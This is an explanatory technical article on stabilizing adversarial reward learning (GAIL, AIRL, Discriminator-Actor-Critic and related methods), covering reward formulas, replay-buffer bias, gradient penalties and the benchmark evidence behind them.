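# Stabilizing and scaling adversarial reward learning in practice

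## How a discriminator becomes a reward, and why its training is unstable

Adversarial reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that replace a hand-written reward with the output of a classifier. The classifier, or discriminator, learns to separate an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner earns reward when the classifier rates its behaviour as expert-like. Both networks train at once, so progress by either one changes the problem the other must solve. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which had early success with images. Researchers applied it to reinforcement learning two years later. These methods can work with only a handful of expert recordings, but training is often unstable, uses a great deal of simulator time and depends heavily on settings.

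A policy is the learner's rule for acting. It takes a state (for a simulated robot, joint angles and speeds) and gives a probability for each possible action (motor torques). Demonstrations are recorded states and actions from an expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy from such data, with either a human or another program as the expert. In the benchmarks below, the expert is another trained policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to collect more of a reward that the environment supplies, but an imitator never sees that reward.

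Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate an expert, uses supervised learning to train a policy to output the expert's action in each recorded state, without running the policy in the environment. When the policy does run, a small error takes it to a state slightly unlike the recorded ones, where its next error is larger, and the errors compound. This compounding matters less with plenty of data.

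Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is the best available, and then trains a policy on that reward. Classical versions need a lot of computation because they must run reinforcement learning again after every adjustment of the reward. The problem also has no unique answer, because many different rewards can explain the same optimal policy, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) note in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

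### The GAIL loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a way around the expensive inner loop. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, which is the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits. If that is the real goal, an algorithm can pursue it directly and skip the search for the expert's reward. Theirs, GAIL, repeats four steps:

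1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Train the discriminator D on those pairs and on the expert's pairs, so that D(s, a) estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert.
3. Give every pair the policy visited the reward -ln(1 - D).
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on those rewards.

In the original version, step 2 is a single gradient step, and step 4 is one step of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

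The notation is easy to misread because papers define D differently. In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is the probability that a pair came from the *learner*, and the policy minimizes the cost ln D. If D is instead the probability that the pair came from the expert, that cost becomes the reward -ln(1 - D) above. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) also defines D as the expert's probability but writes GAIL's reward as ln D, a different formula that behaves differently.

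GAIL is an on-policy method, so each iteration learns only from pairs that the current policy has just produced, and then discards them. An off-policy method also learns from the data of earlier policies, which it stores in a replay buffer. This saves simulator time, but the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of old policies.

### What an ideal discriminator computes

Write ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure at some pair (s, a) and ρ_π for the policy's. Standard classifier training makes the following quantity, summed over all pairs, as large as possible:

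ρ_E ln D + ρ_π ln(1 - D)

A flexible enough discriminator can take any value at any pair, so each pair is a separate problem. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 - D), and therefore

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

The odds D*/(1 - D*) then equal ρ_E/ρ_π, the density ratio. The logarithm of the odds is the logit, ℓ = ln D - ln(1 - D), so for an ideal discriminator

ℓ = ln(ρ_E / ρ_π).

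If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the policy does, D* is 0.75 and the logit is 1.10. If both visit it equally often, D* is 0.5 and the logit is 0. A network trained only with the labels "expert" and "learner" therefore estimates how far the policy under-visits or over-visits each pair.

Substituting D* into the training objective gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a constant (2 ln 2, about 1.39). This divergence adds up how far each distribution is from their equal mixture, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The policy is trained to reduce it. This result assumes unlimited samples from both distributions and an optimal discriminator, and a practical run has neither.

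### Four reward formulas

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, split the method into two steps, estimating the density ratio and turning that estimate into a reward. There are four standard ways to do the second step. Three are named after algorithms: GAIL, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, from Fu and colleagues) and FAIRL (Ghasemipour and colleagues' variant of AIRL). The last three columns of the table give the reward for three values of D, using natural logarithms.

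| Name | Reward | In terms of the logit ℓ | Divergence | D = 0.001 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | -ln(1 - D) | ln(1 + exp ℓ) | Jensen-Shannon | 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| AIRL | ln D - ln(1 - D) | ℓ | reverse KL | -6.91 | 0 | 2.20 |
| ln D | ln D | -ln(1 + exp(-ℓ)) | no common name | -6.91 | -0.69 | -0.11 |
| FAIRL | -ℓ D/(1 - D) | -ℓ exp ℓ | forward KL | 0.007 | 0 | -19.8 |

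The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of two distributions, and its value depends on which distribution the average is taken over. Reverse KL averages over the pairs the policy visits, so it penalizes a policy for going where the expert does not. Forward KL averages over the expert's pairs, so it penalizes a policy for leaving out anything the expert does. Behavioural cloning also minimizes a forward KL, but only between the action probabilities in states the expert visited; its objective does not cover the states the policy will reach by itself. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to find out which of these differences explains the advantage of adversarial methods over cloning, and concluded that matching the distribution of states contributes most.

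The column for D = 0.001 shows the best-known way for GAIL to stall. Early in training the policy performs poorly, and a competent discriminator gives all its actions an expert probability near 0.001, so the GAIL reward is also about 0.001 everywhere. An action twice as expert-like as the rest, with D = 0.002, gets a reward only 0.001 higher, and the policy learns almost nothing from the difference. Rescaling the learning signal can enlarge this difference, but it enlarges the discriminator's errors by the same factor. Under AIRL, the same doubling of D raises the reward by ln 2, or about 0.69, however small D is.

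AIRL's formula gives a poor policy large negative rewards, so where an episode can end early, the policy can improve its total by ending it. Chirra and colleagues ran all four formulas with identical settings on simulated robots and on MinAtar, a set of miniature arcade games. AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on the robots but badly on the games, which they suspect is because the games can end early. FAIRL did badly on both. Its reward peaks at 0.37, where the policy already visits a state-action pair 2.7 times as often as the expert, and falls without limit where the expert visits the pair more often, which Chirra and colleagues think destabilizes training.

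### How AIRL differs from GAIL

AIRL runs the same loop as GAIL but uses a different reward formula and a discriminator with a prescribed form. Fu and colleagues set D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the policy's own probability for the action, which makes the reward f - ln π(a|s). They then split f into g(s) + γh(s') - h(s), where s' is the next state and γ the discount on future reward. The h terms absorb changes to the reward that don't affect the best policy, leaving g as an estimate of the reward itself. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and sufficiently connected, g recovers it up to a constant. GAIL does not recover the reward, because once the policy matches the expert, its discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) therefore does not class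 GAIL fully as inverse reinforcement learning. On ordinary imitation tasks with 50 demonstrations, Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between the two methods (AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL 1,359 on a four-legged "ant" robot, 1,840 and 1,643 on a running "half-cheetah"). But when they disabled two of the ant's legs, a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with -59 for GAIL's old policy and 316 for training on the true reward. Restricting the reward to the state made it transferable but weakened ordinary imitation, with the state-only version scoring only 892 on the half-cheetah.

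Many later papers keep AIRL's reward formula but drop its special discriminator, so "AIRL" in a results table often means only that the reward is the discriminator's logit. GAIL and AIRL are now historical starting points, but researchers still routinely use them as reference points. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states GAIL's objective in its 2016 form, and Chirra and colleagues compared their own method with both GAIL and AIRL.

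### The MuJoCo test

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from one kind of experiment, run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the usual tasks are to make a robot run or hop. The largest task, Humanoid, has 376 numbers in its state and 17 in its action. Ho and Ermon set the pattern by training an expert on each task's true reward, recording trajectories from it, and keeping about 50 state-action pairs from each trajectory. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) copied this set-up and describes the thinning as keeping every 20th time step from a random start. The imitator then trains without the environment reward, which is used only to score the finished policy. Scores are normalized so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

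Converted to that scale, Ho and Ermon's results with the smallest data set for each task look like this:

| Task | Expert trajectories | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | -0.04 | 1.01 |
| Hopper | 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Walker | 4 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Ant | 4 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| Reacher | 4 | 0.82 | -0.61 |

These striking results established GAIL's reputation, but they show an advantage only when expert data is scarce and full of gaps, which is a narrower claim than the table suggests. On Reacher, where a small arm moves to a target, GAIL did worse than random with four trajectories and needed eleven to match cloning. Thinning the trajectories also puts cloning at a disadvantage. Kostrikov and colleagues say the purpose of thinning is to make the task harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories. Cloning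 also improves with more data, reaching 0.84 on HalfCheetah with 25 trajectories.

Ho and Ermon repeated training from seven random starts only for Reacher and three small classic control tasks. Their error bars for the larger robots come from 50 episodes, so they carry little information about how often a training run goes wrong. Fu and colleagues averaged over five runs. Chirra and colleagues used 16 runs per task, with ten demonstrations and the same thinning, and fixed robot episodes at 1,000 steps so that a policy could not gain by stopping early.

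GAIL needs little expert data but a lot of simulation. Its HalfCheetah run took 500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs, 25 million in all, and Humanoid took 75 million. According to Ho and Ermon, this is about as much interaction as TRPO needed to train the experts on the true reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a newer on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), reduced the 25 million to roughly 10 million, which is still far too many for a physical robot.

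### Where the instability comes from

On HalfCheetah with four trajectories, the discriminator has about 200 expert pairs to learn from, against 50,000 new learner pairs in every iteration. Ho and Ermon's discriminator has two hidden layers of 100 units, which for this robot's 23 inputs comes to about 12,600 adjustable weights, enough to memorize 200 points. D then goes to 1 on the recorded pairs and to 0 everywhere else, including on good behaviour that the recording happens to lack. Ho and Ermon had seen the same problem in their theory, where exactly matching a finite sample would forbid the policy every pair outside it. A discriminator that fits the sample perfectly is therefore useless as a reward, and the method depends on the discriminator staying well short of that fit. For this reason practitioners add restraints such as the gradient penalty, a loss term that limits how steeply D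 can change between neighbouring inputs.

Fu and colleagues saw extreme overfitting when they tried an earlier design by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, in which the discriminator classifies whole trajectories, so fifty demonstrations provide only fifty expert examples. The design failed on every task except a simple pendulum. On the half-cheetah it scored -671, while AIRL scored 1,840.

Even when a discriminator generalizes well, the reward it supplies keeps changing, because the denominator of the density ratio is how often the policy visits a state-action pair. If the policy learns to visit a good pair twice as often, the ratio halves and the AIRL reward for that pair drops by 0.69, although the pair is as good as before. This is intended, since the incentive to visit the pair more often has to fade as the policy approaches the expert. But reinforcement learning algorithms usually rely on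 a critic, a second network that estimates the long-run reward of an action, and the critic learned its estimates from rewards that no longer apply. It therefore has to keep up with a changing reward as well as the changing policy it would face in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Stability also depends on how quickly the discriminator learns relative to the policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the alternating procedure converges to the expert's distribution, provided the discriminator reaches its optimum in every iteration. Practical versions take only one or a few gradient steps per iteration. If the discriminator lags behind, it rewards the policy based on an outdated comparison, and the policy can drift into behaviour that the discriminator has not yet learned to reject. Training the discriminator more corrects this, but too much training produces the near-constant rewards of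 the D = 0.001 example.

Chirra and colleagues recorded the discriminator's logits while training with a gradient penalty on a miniature Space Invaders. Most lay between -1 and 0, with a tail reaching about -2. In that main range, the GAIL reward runs from 0.31 to 0.69, which is a usable signal and far from saturation. Their concern is that GAIL rewards poor play too much. In their data, a logit of -2 corresponds to almost random play, but GAIL still gives it a reward of 0.13, which they believe adds noise to the policy's learning. They offer this to explain why a formula they had already found by automated search, which gives almost no reward below a logit of about -1.8, did better than GAIL's. Vanishing rewards are therefore mainly a danger when the discriminator is unrestrained. Ho and Ermon had no gradient penalty, so they kept the policy and discriminator in step by capping the policy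 step and collecting 50,000 fresh pairs per iteration, which accounts for the 25 million simulator steps.

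## Reusing old experience: Discriminator-Actor-Critic

GAIL can imitate an expert from about 200 expert transitions (a transition is a state, an action and the next state). But it may collect 25 million transitions from the learner and discard each batch after one policy update. Kostrikov and colleagues designed Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) to avoid this waste. DAC keeps the learner's transitions in a replay buffer and reuses them to train both the policy and the discriminator.

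### The algorithm

DAC trains its policy with TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy method for continuous actions. TD3 trains two critics, uses the lower of their predictions to counter overestimation, and shifts the policy towards actions with a higher predicted reward. The critics can learn from old transitions because a motor torque applied in a given state has the same effect regardless of which policy chose it.

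DAC repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and add its transitions to the buffer.
2. Draw a random batch from the buffer and another from the expert data, and train the discriminator to tell them apart, with a gradient penalty. Do this as many times as the episode had steps.
3. Draw a batch from the buffer, compute its rewards with the latest discriminator, and update the critics and the policy with TD3. Do this equally often.

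A 1,000-step episode therefore leads to 1,000 discriminator updates and 1,000 TD3 updates. GAIL on HalfCheetah updated its discriminator and its policy once every 50,000 steps.

DAC recomputes the rewards every time it draws a batch, because a reward from an earlier discriminator would reflect an outdated comparison. The paper's pseudocode uses AIRL's reward formula, the discriminator's logit. The discriminator is the same size as Ho and Ermon's. It can easily overfit when it trains on old data, so DAC uses the gradient penalty.

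### What replay does to the reward

Old transitions are less suitable for the discriminator than for the critic. The discriminator has to estimate how often the current policy visits a state-action pair, and old transitions come from other policies. With D as the expert's probability, DAC trains the discriminator to maximize

E_expert[ln D] + E_buffer[ln(1 - D)],

where E is an average over the data named in the subscript. The ideal logit is then ln(ρ_E / ρ_R), where ρ_R is the average occupancy measure of all the policies that filled the buffer. The reward compares the expert with the policy's whole history.

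Suppose that in one state the expert chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and that the current policy already matches it. The buffer also holds data from earlier policies, so A makes up only 50% of its actions in that state. Assume the state is equally common in all the data. With an ideal discriminator, the AIRL reward is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for A and ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61 for B. A policy that matches the expert receives an average reward of 0.37, while one that always chooses A receives 0.59, so training pushes the policy to choose A more often than the expert does. With fresh data from the current policy, both rewards are 0, so the reward favors neither action.

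| Learner data for the discriminator | Share of A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| A few recent policies | 88% | 0.02 | -0.18 |
| Whole buffer | 50% | 0.59 | -1.61 |
| Whole buffer, after a long overshoot | 95% | -0.05 | 0.69 |

The error corrects itself, but slowly. If the policy now always chooses A and the buffer discards nothing, the buffer must grow to five times its size before A's share reaches 90% and the rewards return to zero. The rewards then change sign and push the policy back towards B. Training therefore moves the average of all past policies towards the expert, but the current policy, which is the one the user keeps, can still differ noticeably from the expert.

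Importance weights would remove the mismatch. They multiply each buffer term in the objective by ρ_π / ρ_R, where ρ_π is how often the current policy visits that state-action pair and ρ_R is how often the pair appears in the buffer. In the example, the weights are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which turns the buffer's 50:50 split back into 90:10 and makes both rewards 0. But on a robot with hundreds of state variables, nobody knows either density. Estimating their ratio is the same kind of problem that the discriminator has to solve, and errors in the weights make the discriminator's updates noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out for these reasons and because DAC worked well without them. This empirical justification does not guarantee that the final policy matches the expert.

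### Results and a control without any expert

Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on the MuJoCo tasks with four thinned demonstrations and ten random seeds, averaging ten test episodes per seed. DAC scored higher than GAIL on every task within the first million steps, and they estimate that it needed about ten times fewer simulator steps on average. On HalfCheetah, a million steps is only 20 of GAIL's 500 iterations, so the result concerns learning speed rather than the quality of the final policy. DAC also differs from GAIL in its reinforcement learner, the discriminator's data and the regularization, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction in steps comes from replaying old data to the discriminator.

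DAC also treats the end of an episode differently from GAIL and AIRL, which implicitly give zero reward from that point on. This favours long episodes if the other rewards are positive and short ones if they are negative, so DAC adds an artificial "absorbing" state after the end and lets the discriminator learn its reward. On simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, a policy trained on GAIL's reward without this state failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate.

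Kostrikov and colleagues ran a control experiment to test how much a positive reward can achieve by itself. They used an untrained discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair, so GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.69 at every step. On Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the policy reached a return of about 1,000 without any expert data. This is roughly a third of the expert's return and more than behavioural cloning achieved. A method that uses GAIL's reward and reaches a third of expert performance on Hopper may therefore have learned nothing from the demonstrations.

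### Replay with AIRL's discriminator

Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined DAC's replay with the discriminator that Fu and colleagues designed to recover a reusable reward. Arnob trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also encourages varied actions, and kept DAC's gradient penalty and absorbing states.

This combination has another mismatch. AIRL's discriminator, exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), contains the current policy's probability for the action, which is correct only if the learner data come from that policy, but Arnob's come from the buffer. In the example above, an f that can depend on the action should make exp(f) nine times larger for A than for B, matching the expert's preference. If the discriminator fits the buffer data perfectly, exp(f) is instead 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 for A and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for B,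 a ratio of 81, so the learned reward exaggerates that preference.

Over ten seeds, Arnob found that the method imitated better than DAC on Hopper and Walker2d within a million steps, and about as well on HalfCheetah and Ant after two million. The choice of reward has much weaker evidence behind it. Arnob compared four variants on one task with one seed and kept the best, which depends only on the state and leaves out the -ln π(a|s) term. Arnob also found that DAC itself imitates better with SAC than with TD3, so the choice of learner could explain part of the method's advantage.

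Transfer, the main reason to use AIRL, gave mixed results. A new policy trained on the learned reward solved a maze with a moved wall, though performance varied widely between runs. The same approach failed on the ant with disabled legs, where Fu and colleagues had succeeded. Arnob suggests that the modified ant's proportions may have favoured the original method, but does not settle the question.

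### Weighting the buffer

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, accept that the discriminator is trained on data from a mixture of policies, and they learn that mixture directly. Boosting builds a strong predictor by adding up many weak ones, each trained to correct the errors of the current sum. In their algorithm, AILBoost, the weak predictors are policies, and the final product is the whole collection. At the start of each episode, the program picks one policy at random, according to its weight, and follows it to the end.

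Each iteration collects data from the newest policy, trains the discriminator on the weighted data of all policies so far, and trains another policy on the resulting reward. Each new policy gets weight α, and the older policies' weights are multiplied by 1 - α. In the main experiments α is 0.05, so a policy's weight halves about every 14 iterations. The discriminator samples old data according to these weights, whereas SAC, which trains the policies, samples the buffer uniformly.

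With an ideal discriminator, the reward is again the log ratio of the expert's occupancy to the mixture's, so the new policy in the example above still learns to choose A every time. This is correct here because the mixture chooses A too rarely and the new policy has to compensate. Adding the new policy raises the mixture's share of A from 50% to 52.5%, and after about 32 such additions the share reaches 90%. DAC rewards its policy in the same way, but the user keeps only the last policy.

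Chang and colleagues tested AILBoost on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, using one, five or ten demonstrations and three seeds. Its average score was higher than DAC's, and with a single demonstration it consistently matched the expert. But the chance that AILBoost beats DAC on a randomly chosen task was only about 50%. The higher average therefore comes from large gains on some tasks, and the learning curves show the widest gap on Humanoid Stand, the hardest task. On two tasks with camera images as input, AILBoost matched or beat DAC.

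These results do not isolate the effect of the weights, because AILBoost also updates the discriminator and the policy on a different schedule from DAC. When Chang and colleagues varied this schedule, AILBoost learned much more slowly with many more policy updates per discriminator update, though it still reached expert level. Too few discriminator updates generally hurt performance. They also describe tuning four of AILBoost's settings but do not describe any tuning for DAC. A fair test of the weighting would use the same schedule for both ways of sampling the buffer.

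### How much old data is safe

Reusing only recent data is a simpler remedy. In the table above, a buffer of recent policies with an average of 88% gives rewards close to zero. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, worked out how far back such a buffer can reach without importance weights. They measure regret, which is the performance gap between expert and learner summed over K updates, under the reward that makes this sum largest. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average gap shrinks to zero.

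Let N be the number of recent policies in the buffer, S the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and B the number of new trajectories per update. For a fixed N, two terms in the bound depend on it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they are

H²A(N - 1)√K and √(H³SAK / (BN)).

The left term is the error from using data from outdated policies, and it grows with N. The right term is the sampling error, which shrinks with N because the reward update has more data. They balance when N is proportional to the cube root of S/(HAB), so eight times as many states doubles the best N. Fresher data is better for long episodes, because small differences between policies have more time to lead to different states.

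The algorithm also converges if N grows with K, as long as N grows more slowly than √K. It limits each policy update so that action probabilities change by at most an amount proportional to 1/√K, which keeps the policies in the buffer close to the current one. This argument does not extend to DAC, which puts no such limit on its policy updates and samples from its whole history. The main proof also assumes a finite set of states and actions, unlimited expert data and a reward stored as a table rather than as a neural network.

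Chen and colleagues then tested different values of N. In small grid worlds with four hand-made demonstrations, the learner matched the expert after about 1,000 steps in every room when N = 32. With only current data (N = 1), this took 10,000 steps in the smallest room and more in the larger ones. On three MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds and neural networks, every N above 1 beat N = 1, but very large values brought no significant extra benefit, and the best value varied between tasks without a clear pattern. They report that keeping all past data also works in practice, although their proof does not cover it. These tests support replay more directly than DAC's comparison with GAIL does, because the policy updates are the same for every N.

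*TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a very short replay buffer to train a much larger policy, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The expert data is a fixed set of recordings from another trained model. The discriminator takes only the robot's eight joint positions as input, and its learner examples come from the last four batches of 256 trajectories each. The policy learns only from the current batch, so replay serves to keep the discriminator from overfitting a single batch and does not reduce the interaction needed for policy updates.

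On a simulated pick-and-place task, the share of trials in which the robot succeeded at some point rose from 26.2% to 76.6%. A method with access to the teacher's action probabilities reached 81.6% with a fifth of the interaction. An earlier run with the same short buffer and a low policy learning rate stayed at 26.2%, so the short buffer was not enough by itself. Zhu and Wang also tried random noise as the reward, a control much like DAC's untrained discriminator, and success peaked at 42% during training. This figure is not directly comparable with the other percentages because trials during training use randomly sampled actions, but it shows that success can peak temporarily without imitation. They did not test how much the results vary between training seeds.

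### Other ways to save simulator time

Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, keep the replay buffer and TD3's two critics but remove the separate discriminator. They build fixed reward targets into the critics' training, 0 for expert transitions and -0.69 for the learner's, and the policy learns from the critics. In their experiment, a walking robot reached a return of about 300, close to the expert's level, within 200,000 steps, while GAIL learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return. The experiment covers only one task, with 100 expert trajectories, and they acknowledge high variance during training. GAIL is also their only baseline, so the result does not show an improvement over DAC, which had beaten GAIL seven years earlier.

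A learned simulator can also reduce interaction with the real environment. The practical algorithm in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) still trains its reward on a buffer of the learner's behaviour, but it trains the policy on trajectories from a set of learned models of the environment. In each round it generates one trajectory from every model and keeps the one with the highest estimated return, so the policy's training data depend on the accuracy of the models as well as on the reward.

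In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the interaction needed at the start of training. Earlier experiments had found that when adversarial training starts from a behavioural-cloning policy, the policy quickly gets worse and loses most of its head start. Xu and colleagues trace this to the untrained reward. In their bound on the final performance gap, cloning reduces the part that comes from the initial policy, but the error of the random initial reward remains. That error is divided by the number of updates, so it matters most in short runs.

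Xu and colleagues address this by deriving the initial reward from the cloned policy as well, using the log-probability that the policy gives to an action. They assume that the expert's probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's long-run value. The expert's log-probability then equals the true reward plus terms like the h terms in AIRL, which cancel when comparing the total returns of two policies. A single round of behavioural cloning can therefore initialize both the policy and the reward. Under mild assumptions, they prove a better bound than for adversarial imitation without pretraining, and they report better experimental performance than existing methods. The procedure they analyse updates the reward on trajectories from the newest policy, so the replay mismatch does not arise there.

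## Keeping the reward smooth: gradient penalties in off-policy GAIL

DAC trains its discriminator with a gradient penalty. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) tested off-policy imitation with and without this loss term. Agents trained without it earned almost no reward, while agents trained with it came close to the expert. The title refers to a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its output can change with its input. If the constant is 1, moving the input by one unit changes the output by at most one unit.

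Their base algorithm is SAM (sample-efficient adversarial mimic), which Blondé and Kalousis developed at about the same time as DAC. SAM works much like DAC, and for this study they added TD3's two critics and DAC's absorbing states. The algorithm uses GAIL's reward formula instead of the logit.

### A moving reward on top of an unstable method

Off-policy learning with a critic is fragile even when the environment supplies the reward. The critic is a neural network, so its estimates are approximate. It learns by bootstrapping, so its training target for an action is the reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state, and an error in one estimate spreads to others. It also learns from replayed transitions that the current policy might never produce. The combination of these three properties, which researchers call the "deadly triad", can make the estimates diverge.

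According to Blondé and colleagues, a learned reward makes this worse. The reward is a network's estimate, so its errors add to the critic's. If the reward is 0.1 too high at every step, a critic with a discount of 0.99 overestimates the long-run total by 10. The critic also has to follow a reward that keeps changing. Replay can make the changes more abrupt, because the discriminator trains on random batches from the buffer, and the learner data in those batches can shift a lot from one update to the next.

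A common way to handle rewards whose scale changes is to rescale the critic's targets with running averages. Blondé and colleagues tried two versions, but neither helped, and both did significantly worse than no rescaling on Hopper and Walker2d. The researchers suspect that the averages still contain rewards from outdated discriminators, which slows the critic down when it has to adapt quickly.

### From a peak in the reward to an error in the policy

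The discriminator's overfitting does the most damage, in their view. Suppose it has memorized the expert's recorded actions, so that D is 0.99 in a tiny region around each of them and 0.01 everywhere else. The GAIL reward is then 4.6 inside these regions and 0.01 outside. The damage spreads in three steps:

1. A replayed transition that happens to fall inside a region gives the critic a target about 4.6 higher than its neighbours get. Bootstrapping passes most of this on to the preceding state, so the critic develops narrow peaks too.
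2. SAM's policy is deterministic, and it learns by shifting its action in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. On the flat parts there is no such direction, and beside a peak the slope is very steep. The policy can therefore overfit to a peak that has little to do with good behaviour.
3. The critic's own training suffers as well, because a peak can appear in its prediction or in its target, and either produces a large error for it to correct.

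Summing the actual rewards of a long episode would average out many isolated peaks, but bootstrapping over one step does not. SAM therefore sums the rewards of several steps before using the critic's estimate.

The policy never follows the reward's gradient directly. Blondé and colleagues tested whether it should by adding the reward's gradient to the critic's whenever the two pointed in similar directions. The gradients almost never aligned this way, and the results barely changed. A steep reward therefore does harm mainly through the critic.

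More recent evidence confirms how easily a discriminator can reach this state. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes an experiment with adversarial motion priors (AMP), an adversarial imitation method for animated characters. After training a humanoid to walk, the experimenters froze the policy and retrained the discriminator on its behaviour and the expert's. The discriminator very quickly learned to separate the two perfectly, even though the policy had trained for a long time. The experimenters suggest that during normal training, perfect separation is harder to reach because the policy's data keeps changing.

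### The gradient penalty

Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues introduced the penalty in 2017 for image generators. It adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ - k)²]

Here ∇D is the gradient of D with respect to its input, and its length ‖∇D‖ is the steepest slope of D at that point. The target slope is k, the weight is λ, and E averages over a chosen set of points. Blondé and colleagues use k = 1 and λ = 10. A slope of 1.5 then costs 2.5 and a slope of 3 costs 40, whereas the whole classification loss of a discriminator that always outputs 0.5 is only 1.39. (Their printed classification loss swaps the expert and learner terms, but their text and reward formula treat D as the expert's probability, as here.)

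As written, the formula also penalizes slopes below k, and a flat D receives a penalty of 10. But D only ranges from 0 to 1, so it cannot keep a slope of 1 along a straight line for more than one unit. A one-sided version, which penalizes only slopes above k, gave similar results overall, so the benefit seems to come from limiting those slopes. Lowering the target to k = 0 made the agent perform poorly unless λ was very small, because the policy cannot learn which actions are better from a discriminator with no slope.

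The penalty limits the slope of D, while the critic learns from a reward computed from D. The chain rule gives the slope of each reward formula when D has a slope of 1:

| D | GAIL: -ln(1 - D) | ln D | AIRL: logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 | 11.1 |

Early in training, D is close to 0 on the learner's data. GAIL's reward is then as smooth as D, while the other two can be a thousand times steeper. Blondé and colleagues compare this to training wheels that gradually come off as the policy improves. The same property made GAIL stall in the D = 0.001 example of the first section. A D that rises gently towards the expert gives the policy a usable direction, but a flat D does not.

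They offer this as the reason why GAIL's formula did far better in SAM than the others, including the logit. Early episode endings are a competing explanation. The gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, the only one of their tasks in which an episode cannot end early, so part of the logit's disadvantage probably comes from policies that fall over to avoid accumulating more negative reward. DAC, whose pseudocode uses the logit with the same kind of penalty, learned well, which suggests that a steep reward formula does not prevent learning in every implementation.

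### Spectral normalization and label smoothing

Spectral normalization limits the network's slope by rescaling its weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Dividing the matrix by this value reduces that factor to 1. The usual activation functions have slopes of at most 1, so if every layer is normalized, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

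Computing the singular value exactly after every update would be slow, so implementations estimate it by power iteration. They start with a random vector v of length 1. Each round multiplies v by the matrix W, rescales the result to length 1, multiplies it by the transpose of W, and rescales again to get the next v. This turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv is the estimate. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, starting halfway between the axes gives an estimate of 2.24, and one round improves it to 2.98. The weights change little between updates, so one round per update is usually enough if the program reuses v from the previous update.

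This limit holds for every input, whereas the gradient penalty acts only at the points where it is applied. The limit also doesn't depend on a penalty weight.

One-sided label smoothing replaces the discriminator's training label of 1 for each expert sample with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, and keeps the label 0 for the learner's samples. The average expert label is 0.95, so the ideal discriminator's output is 0.95 times what it would otherwise be. This caps D at 0.95 and the GAIL reward at 3.0. Smoothing therefore limits how large the reward can get, but the reward can still change sharply below that limit.

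### What happened with and without the penalty

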